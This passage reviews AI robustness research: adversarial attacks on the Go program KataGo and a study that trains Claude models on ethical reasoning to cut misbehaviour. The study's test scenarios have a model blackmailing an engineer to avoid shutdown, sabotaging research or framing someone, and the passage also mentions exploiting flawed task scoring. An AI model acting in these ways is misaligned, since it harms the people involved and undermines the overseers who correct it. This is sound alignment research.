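The training still helped. The original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 search steps, while the separately trained attacker won only 4% at the same number of steps after the nine rounds. The final attacker in the series was more successful, but training it took 26% as much computing as KataGo's own training, compared with less than 5% for the separately trained attacker.

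Training a program to defend against a fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, if researchers could find attacks with less computing. Their results don't show how large the collection would have to be.

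### Teaching a language model why

Developers can also train language models on explanations of good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on cases that resembled a known failure.

The failure appeared in fictional scenarios that gave Anthropic's Claude models a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of the tests on average.

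Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical option. In a second version, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to value honesty and openness, while it wrote the responses, then removed those instructions before training. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics. In a third dataset, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice.

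| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, more ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour in similar cases did not help much, even on the original tests. Adding reasons helped much more, and the advice data achieved the same result as the largest set of similar scenarios, though it contained only one twenty-eighth as much text.

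The difference was larger in a broader automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the original test did not improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. This is consistent with the first method being a narrow patch and the second a robust fix. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases like the test makes the remaining problems harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals them.

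Results from production models agree, but they are weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios similar to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

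The quality of the answers in the advice data mattered a great deal, not just the data's difference from the test. Claude wrote each answer and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests instead of about 1%, even though the dilemmas were equally unlike the test. In repair experiments by He and colleagues, models similarly gained more from a violated rule than from a failing input and its correct output.

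Kutasov and colleagues found two other kinds of training that improved behavior on tests unlike the training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, they kept users' requests the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that were no use for those requests. The model then improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The gain was small, but it is fairly direct evidence that variety helps, because the requests did not change.

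None of these experiments varied the size of a failure. They also don't show that a few examples of a failure can protect against its whole class. Three million tokens is a small dataset for a language model, but it contains many dilemmas, and the model learned from carefully revised answers as well as from the dilemmas.

The audits cover only a limited range of behaviour. In a later project, AI systems developed training to correct ten alignment failures. Anthropic cautioned that its evaluations in that project were only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and it had not tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning focused on avoiding harm, so the result does not show whether unrelated training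 would erode them.

Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods are a complete solution. For example, they don't believe the methods would make a model less likely to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored if those tasks encourage it to. They also ran most of their experiments on two classes of Claude model, Sonnet and Haiku, and caution that the methods may work less well on more capable models, although they have seen no sign of this so far.
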